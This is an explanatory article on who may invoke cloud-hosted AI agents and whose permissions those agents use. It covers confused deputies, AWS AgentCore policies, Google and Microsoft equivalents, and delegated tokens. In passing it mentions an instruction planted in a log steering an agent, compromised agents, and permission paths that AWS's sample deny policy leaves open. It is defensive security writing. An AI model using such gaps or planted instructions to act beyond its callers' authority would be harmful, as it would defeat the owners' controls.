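# Who may invoke an AI agent runtime: access control for agents that act on cloud infrastructure

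## What is an agent runtime, and why does it matter who can call it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to answer customer questions, work on software, and maintain the servers and storage they rent from cloud providers. An operations agent might read a server's logs, find that a process has run out of memory, and restart the process.

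An agent runtime is a hosted service that receives a request, runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls, and returns the result. Cloud providers sell these runtimes. A tool call is a structured instruction that names a tool and its arguments, and the runtime executes it. The caller is whoever sends the request, whether a person at a chat window, a program on a timer, or another agent.

Access control for agent runtimes determines which callers may start an agent and what the agent may do once it runs. The choice of callers matters mainly because an agent in a cloud account usually has its own permissions, so anyone who can start it may be able to use it to do things they could not do themselves.

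### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer types "the checkout page is slow, find out why" into her company's internal chat tool. The chat tool sends the sentence to the agent's endpoint, the network address where the runtime receives requests. The runtime checks who is calling. If it accepts the request, it opens a session, a working space for this conversation, and passes the sentence to the model along with a description of each tool the agent has.

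The model only produces text, so it cannot reach a server itself. Some of that text is a tool call, such as one to read the last hour of checkout logs. The runtime turns the tool call into an ordinary request to the cloud's logging service. The logging service checks that the request has the right permission and returns the logs, and the runtime adds them to what the model reads next. The model may then produce a tool call to get the server's memory figures, another to restart the service, and finally an answer for the engineer.

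*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, describes the same sequence in general terms: the model receives tool definitions and emits a structured call, the host executes it, and the result may influence what the model does next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that an agent may go back for tools and data several times before it returns a response. One sentence from a caller can therefore set off many actions that the caller never listed.

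For each of those actions, the service receiving the request must verify whose authority it is made under. In security, a principal is any identity to which a system can grant permissions, whether a person, a service or an agent. Code on a cloud platform normally acts under a role, which is a principal that the account's owner creates for this purpose and gives permissions. An agent's execution role is the role its code acts under.

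Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an agent-hosting service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs each session in a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and files for up to eight hours, according to *microVMs*, a page of the product's documentation. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that code in that machine fetches temporary credentials for the execution role from a local address and uses them for operations such as reading stored files. The runtime has already admitted the request by then, so the caller can benefit from the credentials without holding them.

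AWS warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain the same credentials. So the execution role, not the list of tools, limits what a session can do in the cloud account. An agent that can write and run its own code can delete storage without a "delete" tool if its role permits it.

### Who is this, and may they do it?

Authentication, which establishes who is making a request, is easily confused with authorisation, which determines whether they may do what they ask. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder whose terms are still in daily use, defines authenticating as verifying a requester's identity and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. Surapani and colleagues keep the terms apart because each goes with a different failure. A runtime that skips authentication lets strangers call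 it, while one that authenticates everyone but doesn't check authorisation lets every employee do everything the agent can do.

An agent runtime needs authorisation in two places. Inbound authorisation is the decision whether a caller may invoke the agent. Outbound authorisation is the decision whether the agent may perform an action on another system. In AgentCore, as AWS sets it out, a caller presents either AWS credentials or a token from the company's login provider, and the runtime rejects a request whose token is invalid. Going outwards, the agent can reach other services with credentials that a user has delegated to it or with credentials of its own. (AWS labels both directions "authentication", though each also governs access.)

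The two decisions are based on different information. When the runtime decides whether to admit the engineer, it has her identity but can't check her actions, because the model hasn't chosen any yet. The logging service later decides whether to release the logs based on the requested action and the execution role. It doesn't have the engineer's identity unless the runtime has passed it along. Both decisions can therefore be correct by their own rules and still give the engineer logs she has no right to see.

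The model sits between these two decisions and makes neither. Surapani and colleagues write that the model proposes a call and the system must still decide whether to allow it. They assume that language models are unreliable judges of permission, not that they are malicious. If an owner writes "never restart a service for an analyst" into the agent's instructions, the model receives that text, but the execution role can still restart the service.

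### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the usual reference for least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). Their main reason was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another, which makes unintended or improper uses less likely.

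An agent can cause harm without an attacker. For example, it might misread a log and delete the wrong disk, but only if it has permission to delete disks.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage with a permission it does need, if someone else can steer how the program uses it. The standard example is a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

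Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory. Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

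Hardy rejects each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

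Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with two sets of authority, the customer's and its own. It was supposed to use its own to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one applied to each. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use for a given operation, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit its use. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler one for the output file, and he cannot give it one for the billing file because he has none. Hardy worked for a company that built an operating system on capabilities, so he was not neutral about the remedy, but one can accept his diagnosis without it.

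A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) expresses this as four conditions. Let Priv(U) be the set of privileges that a user U holds, and Priv(D) the set that a deputy D holds. Each privilege pairs an object with a right over it, such as the billing file and the right to write. D is a confused deputy when some privilege is not in Priv(U), that privilege is in Priv(D), U sends D a request, and D exercises the privilege as a result.

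The four conditions help identify who could gain what, but they are too broad to be a test of wrongdoing. The compiler's writing of the statistics file meets all of them. The compiler had the right to write that file, the customer did not, and the write followed from the customer's request. Yet the write was legitimate, because the staff had given the compiler its licence for that purpose. Organisations often lend authority this way. A payroll program lets an employee change her bank details in a database she cannot open herself, and nobody objects because the program changes only her record. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement a protected subsystem, meaning a program in its own domain that others may call only at designated entry points. Lending authority through an entry point is safe when the owner knows what the entry point can do.

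### What an agent adds

An agent's entry point accepts any sentence. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that in a conventional system, programmers fix in code which component calls which. An agent works out its sequence of calls while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read along the way. The owner of a payroll program can read the code and list every permission a request will use, but an agent's owner cannot, because the request states a goal and the permissions depend on the route the model takes.

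Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service. Both produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, and permission to read them does not necessarily include permission to share them. The agent may not know that it needs a resource until it has seen an earlier result, so whoever grants its authority does so before the plan is complete.

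This makes least privilege hard to apply. Under that principle, an owner grants only the permissions a job requires, which supposes that someone can say in advance what those are. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". An owner who is unsure will be tempted to grant broad permissions so that the agent does not get stuck, and each extra permission adds to what a caller can reach. Hardy's remark about the licence also applies here. Adding a permission to an execution role changes what every existing caller might obtain, even if the agent's code and its list of callers stay the same.

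An agent can be misused like the program in Hardy's story, but the user doesn't need to know a secret file name. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a logged-in user who asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it acts as a confused deputy. Stronger passwords would not help, because the system has authenticated the user correctly. It also needs to check whether this user may see that data. The caller can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf. The receiving agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction.

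### Ana, Ben and the operations agent

A small hypothetical company uses an operations agent to look after the servers behind its web shop. The agent's execution role has six permissions. Ana, an on-call engineer, deals with faults at any hour. Ben, an analyst, studies how the shop performs.

| Permission | Operations agent | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read metrics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
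| Restart a service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change a service's size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read secrets | Yes | No | No |
| Delete storage | Yes | No | No |

Metrics are continuous measurements such as load and response time. Changing a service's size means giving it more or less computing power, which changes the bill. Secrets are the passwords and keys that programs use to access one another.

Suppose the company lets Ben call the agent, and the agent acts only under its own role. Ben stands to gain the permissions that the agent has and he lacks, which are restarting services, resizing them, reading secrets and deleting storage. He had two permissions and can now, in principle, bring about actions under six. Ana also gains, but less, since she lacks only the permissions to read secrets and delete storage.

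Ben can cause a problem without meaning any harm. Suppose he asks why the morning sales report is late. The agent reads the logs and metrics, which Ben could have read himself, finds that the database service has stopped responding, and restarts it. That may be the right fix, or an engineer may have deliberately left the service alone while partway through a delicate repair. Either way, Ben's question led to a restart, even though the company had decided that analysts should not restart services.

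Every check worked. The runtime confirmed that the caller was Ben, who was on the list of permitted callers. The cloud platform confirmed that the restart request came from the execution role, which had the required permission. But nothing checked whether Ben himself was allowed to perform the restart.

The four permissions Ben gains differ in how far the damage can spread. A company can undo a change of size within minutes, at some cost. Deleted storage may be gone for good. If the agent gives Ben a database password, he can keep using it without the agent, even if the company takes him off the list of callers the next day.

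Six is an upper bound, because the model may decline a request or never try the restart, and Ben may never ask for anything unusual. But a company that relies on this is leaving to the model's judgement a decision that the company had previously written down as a rule.

AWS advises customers to avoid the problem by ensuring that the execution role has "equal or fewer privileges than the users who can invoke it". AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* repeats the advice and counts access controls among the customer's responsibilities, so whoever sets up the agent must compare the role's privileges with those of its callers. If Ana is the only caller, the role may hold her four permissions, but the company must remove its access to secrets and its power to delete storage. If Ben may call the agent too, the role can hold only his two permissions, and the agent can tell Ana that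 a service needs restarting but cannot restart it. The company could instead stop Ben from calling the agent, run a separate agent for analysts, or have the agent take account of each caller's permissions when it acts.

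## How does a cloud platform decide whether a caller may invoke an agent?

To keep Ben from calling the operations agent, the company needs rules that the cloud platform can apply to each request. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the owner writes these rules in three places: the runtime's settings, the permissions of the people and programs that might call, and policies on the agent itself. AWS applies all of them before the model receives any text.

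### Signed requests and access tokens

By default, an AgentCore runtime accepts signed AWS requests. The caller signs the request with credentials for an AWS user or role, and AWS checks the signature to identify the sender. Programs that run inside AWS usually already have a role, and AWS recommends this method for calls between services.

The owner can instead configure the runtime to accept access tokens. An access token is a signed, usually short-lived credential that identifies its holder, the service it is for and what it permits. It comes from an identity provider, the system through which a company's staff log in. According to AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, the runtime checks the token's issuer, intended service, requesting application and scopes (named permissions) against values the owner has set. The owner can also require custom claims,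 which are further statements in the token, such as the holder's department.

A runtime cannot accept both kinds of credential at once, but its owner can create a separate version for each. A company whose engineers log in through a browser and whose alarms invoke the agent using an AWS role therefore has two access configurations to maintain.

Whether callers sign their requests or present tokens also limits what later rules can do. A policy can name Ana's role and leave out Ben's if callers sign their requests, but if they present tokens, a policy on the agent must use a wildcard that applies to everyone. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* adds that such a policy cannot check the caller's AWS account or organisation, because a request with a token includes neither, though it can check which network the request comes from. AWS rejects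 any request without a valid token before it reads the policy, so the wildcard does not open the agent to the public.

Ana and Ben, however, both have valid tokens. They log in through the same provider and use the same chat tool, so their tokens have the same issuer and application. If the owner enters only the provider's address and the chat tool's identifier, the runtime admits everyone who can log in to the chat tool. To admit only Ana, the company must have the provider put something in her token that Ben's lacks, such as a claim for on-call engineers, and set the runtime to require it.

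### Allow, deny and silence

For a signed request, AWS next reads two kinds of policy. An identity-based policy belongs to a user or role and lists what that principal may do and to which resources. A resource-based policy belongs to the agent and lists who may use it. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets out how the two combine. If any policy explicitly denies the action, AWS refuses the request, even if another policy allows it. Otherwise, AWS accepts the request if at least one policy allows the action and refuses it if none does.

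| Caller's own policy | Agent's policy is silent | Agent's policy allows | Agent's policy denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
| Is silent | Denied | Allowed | Denied |
| Denies | Denied | Denied | Denied |

These outcomes hold within one AWS account. A rule the customer sets for its whole organisation can still block a request that both policies allow.

The result in the top left cell surprises people. Suppose the owner gives the operations agent a policy that allows Ana's role and doesn't mention Ben's. If an administrator has given Ben's role a broad policy that allows every AgentCore action, Ben can still call the agent, because his own policy allows it and nothing denies it. To keep him out, the owner must narrow Ben's policy or add an explicit denial to the agent's.

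A test from December 2025 demonstrates the second method. Kamino (2025), in *[Update] I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support*, put a web address in front of an agent, with a small program behind it that passed on each request. At first Kamino could invoke the agent through the web address or, as an administrator, directly from the AWS console. Kamino then attached a policy that denied everyone except the program's role. Requests through the web address still worked, but AWS refused the administrator.

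Such a denial only holds while the policy stays in place. Someone with full administrative rights can normally edit or delete it, so an owner also needs to control who may change policies. AWS has separate permissions for writing and deleting a resource-based policy. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* classifies both as "write" permissions, not "permissions management", although they let the holder change who has access. An auditor who looks only for permissions labelled "permissions management" will miss them.

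### The runtime and its endpoint

For each invocation, AWS checks both the runtime and the endpoint through which the request arrives. Each endpoint points to a particular version of the runtime, and the default endpoint always points to the latest. The runtime and its endpoints can each have their own policy, so an owner could let analysts use the released version of an agent and keep a test version for engineers.

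A denial on either the runtime or the endpoint stops a request. But a denial on an endpoint covers only that endpoint, so an owner who wants to exclude Ben from every version should put the denial on the runtime.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which policies must allow a request. In its table of outcomes, a request is allowed if the agent's policy allows the action and the caller's own policy neither allows nor denies it. But the rule for runtimes and endpoints, on the same page, requires the caller's own policy to allow the action on both the runtime and the endpoint. It also requires any policy attached to either resource to allow the action.

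In Kamino's test, the endpoint's policy contained a denial with one exception and no statement allowing anything. Under the stricter rule, AWS should have refused the small program too, because the endpoint had a policy that did not allow it. AWS admitted the program, which matches the table. But the program's role had its own permission to invoke the agent, so the test doesn't show what happens to a caller without that permission. An owner can avoid the question by allowing the caller in both resources' policies and in the caller's own policy.

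### Callers from another account

Many companies offer an agent to customers who have their own AWS accounts. AWS accepts a request from a customer's account only if both sides allow it: the caller's own policy must allow the invocation, and so must the policies on both the runtime and the endpoint.

A call between accounts needs permission from both because different administrators control each one. If the caller's policy were enough, any AWS customer could give itself access to another customer's agent. If the agent's policy were enough, the agent's owner could authorise another company's staff to send data to it without the approval of that company's administrators. Within one account, the same administrators are responsible for both policies, so permission in either one can be enough.

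The grant must cover both the runtime and the endpoint because AWS evaluates each separately and denies cross-account requests unless a policy explicitly allows them. If the owner grants access to the runtime but forgets the endpoint, the request fails. This mistake is safe because it only blocks access, and the customer will soon report that the agent does not work.

Before AgentCore had resource-based policies, an outside caller would typically have had to assume a role in the owner's account, and the owner had to create and maintain such roles for each customer. With a resource-based policy, the customer's staff call from their own account under their own roles, and the owner can find the list of outside callers in one place.

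### One request allowed, one refused

AWS describes a hypothetical software company that runs a customer-service agent for two tenants, meaning customers that each have a separate area within a shared service. Example Corp, a retailer, may call the agent from any network. AnyCompany, a healthcare firm whose staff ask about patients' bills, may call it only from its private network, a closed section of the cloud that AnyCompany controls.

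The software company puts the same two statements about AnyCompany's application role in the runtime's policy and the endpoint's policy. The first allows the role to invoke the agent, and the second denies the invocation if the request comes from outside the approved private network.

Suppose AnyCompany's billing application calls from inside that network:

1. AWS checks the signature and establishes that the caller is AnyCompany's application role.
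2. The role's own policy, in AnyCompany's account, allows it to invoke this runtime and this endpoint.
3. The runtime's policy allows the role. The denial doesn't apply, because the request carries the approved network's identifier.
4. The endpoint's policy gives the same result, and AWS admits the request.

Suppose a developer at AnyCompany uses the same role from a laptop at home. The signature is valid, the role's own policy allows the call, and the runtime's policy allows the role. But the request came over the public internet, so it carries no private network identifier. AWS treats a missing identifier as different from the approved one, so the denial applies and AWS refuses the request. An administrator at AnyCompany can't reverse this by giving the developer more permissions, because a denial overrides every allowance.

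Saving one of these policies in AWS replaces the old one entirely, so a later edit can easily drop a statement by mistake. If the software company adds a third tenant and accidentally omits Example Corp's statement, Example Corp loses access and will report it. Omitting AnyCompany's denial is harder to catch. AnyCompany's role can then call from anywhere, but everything keeps working, so nobody has a reason to notice unless they test a request that should fail.

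The policies also don't limit what the agent can read once a caller has invoked it. Both tenants share the agent's execution role, so if that role can read both companies' customer records, the network rule won't stop the agent from reading AnyCompany's data to answer a question from Example Corp.

### Separate permissions for separate ways in

AgentCore has several permissions that let a caller start or use an agent, and they differ greatly in what they give away.

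| Way in | Permission | What the caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke the runtime | InvokeAgentRuntime | Send the agent a request, which the agent's own code handles |
| Invoke for a named user | InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser, as well as the above | Send a request and state which user it is for |
| Run a command | InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand | Run a command inside an active session without going through the model |
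| Open a shell | InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell | Type commands into an active session interactively |
| Invoke a managed harness | InvokeHarness and InvokeAgentRuntime | Send a request to a ready-made agent that AWS hosts |

A caller with the command permission chooses exactly what to run, whereas in an ordinary invocation the model and the agent's code choose the actions. The command also runs inside the virtual machine where the execution role's credentials are available, which makes the permission open to abuse. AWS therefore advises against letting everyone who can invoke an agent run commands in it. Reasonable uses include running tests and building software, which always follow the same steps and gain nothing from a model.

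Permission to invoke an agent for a named user is meant for applications that keep their own records of who is logged in. The application calls under its own role and attaches a user identifier, which the agent can use to obtain that user's credentials for other services. AgentCore treats the identifier as plain text and does not check it, so a program with this permission could name Ana when Ben is the one using it. AWS advises owners to give the permission only to trusted programs, which should take the identifier from the user's login and not from anything the user types. The owner should deny the permission outright if nobody needs it.

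In AgentCore, a harness is a managed agent loop that the customer configures and AWS runs on top of the runtime. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, a caller needs both the harness permission and the runtime permission to invoke one. AWS describes the security boundary as the same as a plain runtime's, despite the second permission. A caller with both permissions can use every tool on the harness. With each request, it can also change the model's settings and add instructions from any source it chooses, which the harness does not vet. AWS leaves the customer's application to remove such settings before forwarding a request from someone the customer doesn't fully trust.

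Because these permissions are separate, denying one can leave other paths open. AWS publishes a sample policy meant to make a gateway the only way to reach a runtime. It denies InvokeAgentRuntime to everyone except the gateway's role, but it doesn't include the command permissions or the permission for streaming connections. Kamino, whose own policy has the same limitation, warns readers to check for other open paths after blocking one.

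AWS's pages differ on which permissions a caller needs to run a command, so it is unclear whether the sample policy blocks commands. According to the harness documentation, a caller needs both InvokeAgentRuntime and the command permission, but the AWS permissions reference lists only the command permission. If the reference is right, a principal with the command permission could get past the sample policy. Both pages list a single permission for the interactive shell, so denying ordinary invocation would not block it. An owner who copies the sample should deny each of these permissions by name.

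Broad ready-made policies also cause this problem. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* offers a full-access policy for people who build agents, which includes permission to obtain an agent token for any user identifier the caller supplies. AWS recommends copying only the statements an application needs. If an administrator attaches the full policy to Ben's role so that he can try his own agent, Ben may also gain rights over the operations agent.

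Permission to invoke an agent does not let Ben assume its execution role directly. A separate rule on the role, called a trust policy, determines who can assume it. AWS's template allows only the AgentCore service to do so, and only when it acts for the owner's account. A review that checks only who can assume the role will therefore not show that Ben can invoke the agent.

### How Google and Microsoft open an agent to callers

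Google and Microsoft both verify a caller's identity and then check for a grant of access, but they attach that grant differently. The details below are from late 2025. Both companies often rename products and roles, so an owner should check the current documentation before setting up access.

Google hosted agents on Vertex AI Agent Engine. A caller presents a Google access token for a person or for a service account, which is an identity for a program. Google then checks whether the caller has permission to query the deployed agent. Owners usually grant this permission through the Vertex AI User role, which also includes many other permissions on the platform. A role granted on a project (Google's unit for grouping resources) applies to everything in that project, so anyone who receives Vertex AI User there can query all of its agents. The owner can instead create a custom role with fewer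 permissions.

AWS requires a grant from both sides when the caller and the agent are in different accounts, while Google ordinarily requires one only from the agent's owner, who names the outside identity in it. The caller's administrators can restrict what their staff reach in other ways, but they have to set this up.

In Microsoft Foundry, the caller presents a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, and the platform checks which roles they have on the agent's project or on a larger unit that contains it. The Azure AI User role on a project lets someone work with all the agents in it. When the owner publishes an agent, Foundry gives it its own endpoint and resource, and the owner can then grant access to that agent alone.

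Azure SRE Agent is closer to the operations agent in the example. It is a finished Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud services and can propose or carry out repairs. Microsoft divides its users into readers, who can look at the agent's work; standard users, who can also talk to it and ask for actions; and administrators, who can approve those actions and change the agent's settings. The company could make Ben a standard user and Ana an administrator, so that Ben's question about the late report leads to a proposed restart that Ana must approve. AgentCore's permission to invoke a runtime does not distinguish between asking and approving, so a customer who wants that distinction has to build it.

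| | AWS: AgentCore | Google: Agent Engine | Microsoft: Foundry and SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's credential | Signed AWS request or identity provider's token, one per runtime | Google access token | Entra ID token |
| Where the grant sits | Caller's policy, agent's policy, or both; token claims if the runtime uses tokens | Role on the project or a unit above it | Role on the agent, its project or a unit above it |
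| Grant that admits too many | A caller's policy that covers all runtimes | Vertex AI User on a whole project | Azure AI User on a whole project |
| Caller from outside | Grants on both sides, covering runtime and endpoint | Grant on the owner's side | Owner admits the identity to its directory, then assigns a role |
| Asking separate from approving | Customer must build it | Customer must build it | Built into SRE Agent's roles |

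The effects of an owner's carelessness also differ by platform. On Google and in Foundry, a grant on a project also covers agents that colleagues add later, without requiring anyone to decide who should call them. An AWS policy that names one runtime does not cover new ones, though a policy with a wildcard does. Naming individual runtimes gives AWS owners finer control but leaves them with more policies to keep consistent.

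### Programs, channels and alerts as callers

In all these systems, the platform checks the identity that sends the request, which is often a program. In Kamino's test, the agent's policy permitted only the small program's role. AWS enforced that policy exactly as written and refused even an authenticated administrator. But the agent answered Kamino's requests to the web address in front of the program, though they carried no login or other credential. The setup was a demonstration, and Kamino did not propose it as a finished design.

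A chat channel can produce the same result less visibly. Suppose the company allows only the chat tool's role to invoke the operations agent. The agent's policy then lists one role, but if the channel has forty members, all forty can send requests to the agent. Whoever manages the channel can add another person without changing any cloud permissions. If the company removes Ben from every AWS policy but leaves him in the channel, he can still send requests to the agent.

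AWS recommends putting a gateway in front of a runtime, where it can apply further rules about who may do what. The owner then allows only the gateway's role to call the runtime. But any principal that can assume that role can call the runtime as if it were the gateway, so AWS tells owners to let only the gateway assume it.

A runtime can still identify a person who calls through an intermediary. AWS describes a chat application in which an employee logs in with company credentials and the runtime checks the employee's own access token, so it can accept or reject that employee. An owner can also have the runtime require both a valid token and evidence that the request came through a gateway. If the requests are signed instead, the managed harness does not carry a user's identity into the agent's tool calls, which affects whose permissions the agent can use.

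If the application calls under its own role, the platform cannot check individual users, so the application must decide whether Ben may use the agent and keep his conversations separate from Ana's. AgentCore isolates sessions from one another, but AWS leaves it to the application to record which session belongs to which user. An application that mixes them up could let Ben continue a session that Ana started, and the runtime would not block the request because both users' requests come from the same permitted caller.

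A trigger is anything that starts an agent without a direct request from a person, such as a schedule, an alert or a message from another service. The company might set the operations agent to run every night, or whenever the checkout page slows down. The platform then authorises the role of the scheduler or the alerting service.

In that case, access depends on who can set off or change the trigger. If Ben can edit the nightly schedule, including the text it sends, he can instruct the agent without having permission to invoke it. If he can only generate enough traffic to slow the checkout page, he can start the agent but has less influence over what it does. To find out who can use the agent in practice, its owner has to trace each permitted program back to the people who can direct it, including through any other programs that call it.

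A cloud service works for many customers at once, so an owner who grants access to the provider's event or function service in general might also let in another customer who uses that service. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the cloud service as the deputy. AWS advises owners who grant access to one of its services to specify the account and the resource that the service must be acting for. The grant then covers the company's own alarm function, for example, but not another customer's function.

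## Whose permissions should an agent use when it acts for someone?

If the company lets Ben call the operations agent and follows AWS's advice to limit the execution role to what every caller may do, the agent can't restart services for Ana. To serve both properly, the agent needs different permissions depending on who calls it.

### Four models of authority

The operations agent currently acts under its own identity. Its execution role is the same whoever calls it, so an attacker who takes control of the agent during one of Ben's sessions gets all six permissions. The cloud platform's log attributes every restart to the role, so the company has to compare times with the runtime's records to find out who asked for it. This model is the usual choice for nightly jobs because the agent can work when no user is present.

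The agent could instead use the user's full identity by presenting Ana's credentials or a token that other services can't tell apart from hers. When Ben uses the agent, it then has only his two permissions. But Ana's login probably also gives access to her email and pay records, so a compromised agent could reach those too. The log records every action under Ana's name, so she can't show that the agent resized the database. For the agent to work overnight, somebody has to store credentials that let it pass as Ana.

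A delegated token names both Ana and the agent, identifies the service it is for, and lists what the agent may do there on her behalf. An attacker who compromises the agent can use the tokens it already has until they expire, and any others it can still obtain. If the service logs both names, an investigator will find "operations agent, for Ana". When no user is present, the agent needs a delegation that someone made in advance.

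A narrow capability covers a single task, such as restarting the checkout service once in the next ten minutes. The worst a compromised agent can do with it is restart that service at a bad moment. Anyone who holds a simple capability can use it, so the log may record only that somebody did, and the company needs a separate record of who issued it and to whom. Ana can issue a capability in the afternoon for a job that runs at night, if she can predict what the job will need.

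| Model | What a compromised agent can do | What the log shows | With no user present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | Everything the execution role permits | The agent | Works |
| Borrowed identity | Everything the user can do, in every system that accepts the identity | The user | Needs stored user credentials |
| Delegated token | What its tokens permit, and any it can still obtain | User and agent, if the service records both | Needs a delegation made in advance |
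| Narrow capability | One task, until the capability expires | Use of the capability | Works if someone issued it beforehand |

Some designs keep the credential away from the agent. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation, so an attacker who controls the agent cannot steal the credential from it.

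### Calculating effective authority

What the company wants is an agent that does only what its caller could do, what the agent's owner permits and what the task calls for. Let Priv(U) be the set of permissions that user U holds, Priv(A) the set that agent A holds, and Grant(T) the set that someone has approved for task T. The agent's effective authority is the set of permissions that belong to all three:

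Eff(U, A, T) = Priv(U) ∩ Priv(A) ∩ Grant(T)

Suppose that for repair tasks, the company approves reading logs, reading metrics and restarting a service. Ana and Ben each ask the agent to find out why the checkout page is slow and fix it.

| Permission | Ana | Ben | Agent | Task | Effective for Ana | Effective for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
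| Read metrics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart a service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change a service's size | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read secrets | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete storage | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Under this rule, the agent can restart the service for Ana, but for Ben it can only diagnose the problem and may suggest that he call Ana. The agent can't act as a confused deputy, because every permission it can use is in Priv(U), the caller's own permissions. The owner can use Priv(A) to keep the agent out of things that Ana may open herself, such as her email. Grant(T) limits the agent to the permissions granted for the task, so an instruction planted in a log can't make it resize a service during a repair, even if the caller is allowed to.

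The calculation is more complicated than it looks. Each permission pairs an action with the thing it applies to, so Ana might be able to read the checkout logs but not the payroll logs. Different systems also name their permissions differently. Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance* that checking whether one scope is narrower than another requires an ordering of the scopes, which depends on the field. For instance, the company would have to decide whether "maintain the database" includes "restart the database".

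The rule also does not stop the agent from misusing the permissions it still has. It may restart the wrong service for Ana, or restart the right one during a sale.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the operations agent, working for Ana, finds a full disk and asks a storage agent to free some space. The storage agent can read logs, read metrics and delete storage. The request covers reading metrics and deleting storage.

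At each step, the next agent should start from the authority that reached it and intersect that with its own permissions and the new task's grant. If E₀ = Priv(U), then for the nth agent in the chain:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ ∩ Priv(Aₙ) ∩ Grant(Tₙ)

An intersection can only remove permissions, so each Eₙ is a subset of the one before it and therefore of Priv(U), a property called attenuation. For Ana, E₁ is reading logs, reading metrics and restarting a service. Intersecting E₁ with the storage agent's permissions and the new grant leaves only reading metrics. The storage agent can report which files fill the disk but can't delete them, and Ana couldn't have deleted them either.

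Suppose the storage agent checks only its immediate caller, the operations agent. Both agents have permission to delete storage and the request includes deletion, so the calculated permissions are now reading metrics and deleting storage. The storage agent therefore deletes the files. Each agent has confirmed that the request it received came from a principal with the right permission, but together they have let Ana delete storage, which the company did not allow her to do.

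A later agent can't correct the mistake, because it starts from the set of permissions it receives, and nothing in that set shows that the delete permission was included in error. In a chain of five agents, all five must therefore calculate the permissions correctly.

Delegation can also branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out. The storage agent might be working for Ana and Ben at the same time. It then needs to calculate permissions separately for each request, because if it pooled its callers' permissions, Ben would gain all of Ana's.

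### Token exchange

The operations agent can do none of this unless the service it calls learns who asked. OAuth, the family of standards by which one application obtains limited access to another on a user's behalf, has a procedure for this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in January 2020 and usually known as RFC 8693, define how a program trades one token for another. For Ana's question about the checkout page, it could work as follows:

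1. Ana logs in to the chat tool, which sends her access token to the agent runtime along with her question.
2. The agent's code sends that token to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It adds a token that identifies the agent, and asks for permission to read logs at the logging service.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can carry a "may act" claim that names the agents she has authorised.
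4. The server returns a new token. Its subject is Ana, its "actor" claim names the operations agent, and it is valid only at the logging service. In one of the standard's examples the new token lasts one minute.
5. The agent's code presents the token, and the logging service decides whether to release the logs.

Two of the four models differ in whether the agent's code sends the agent's own token along with Ana's. If it sends only Ana's, the new token that the authorisation server issues can name only Ana, and the agent impersonates her. Jones and colleagues write that, as far as the recipient of such a token can tell, it is dealing with Ana herself. If the code sends both tokens, the server still decides whether to issue one that names both Ana and the agent.

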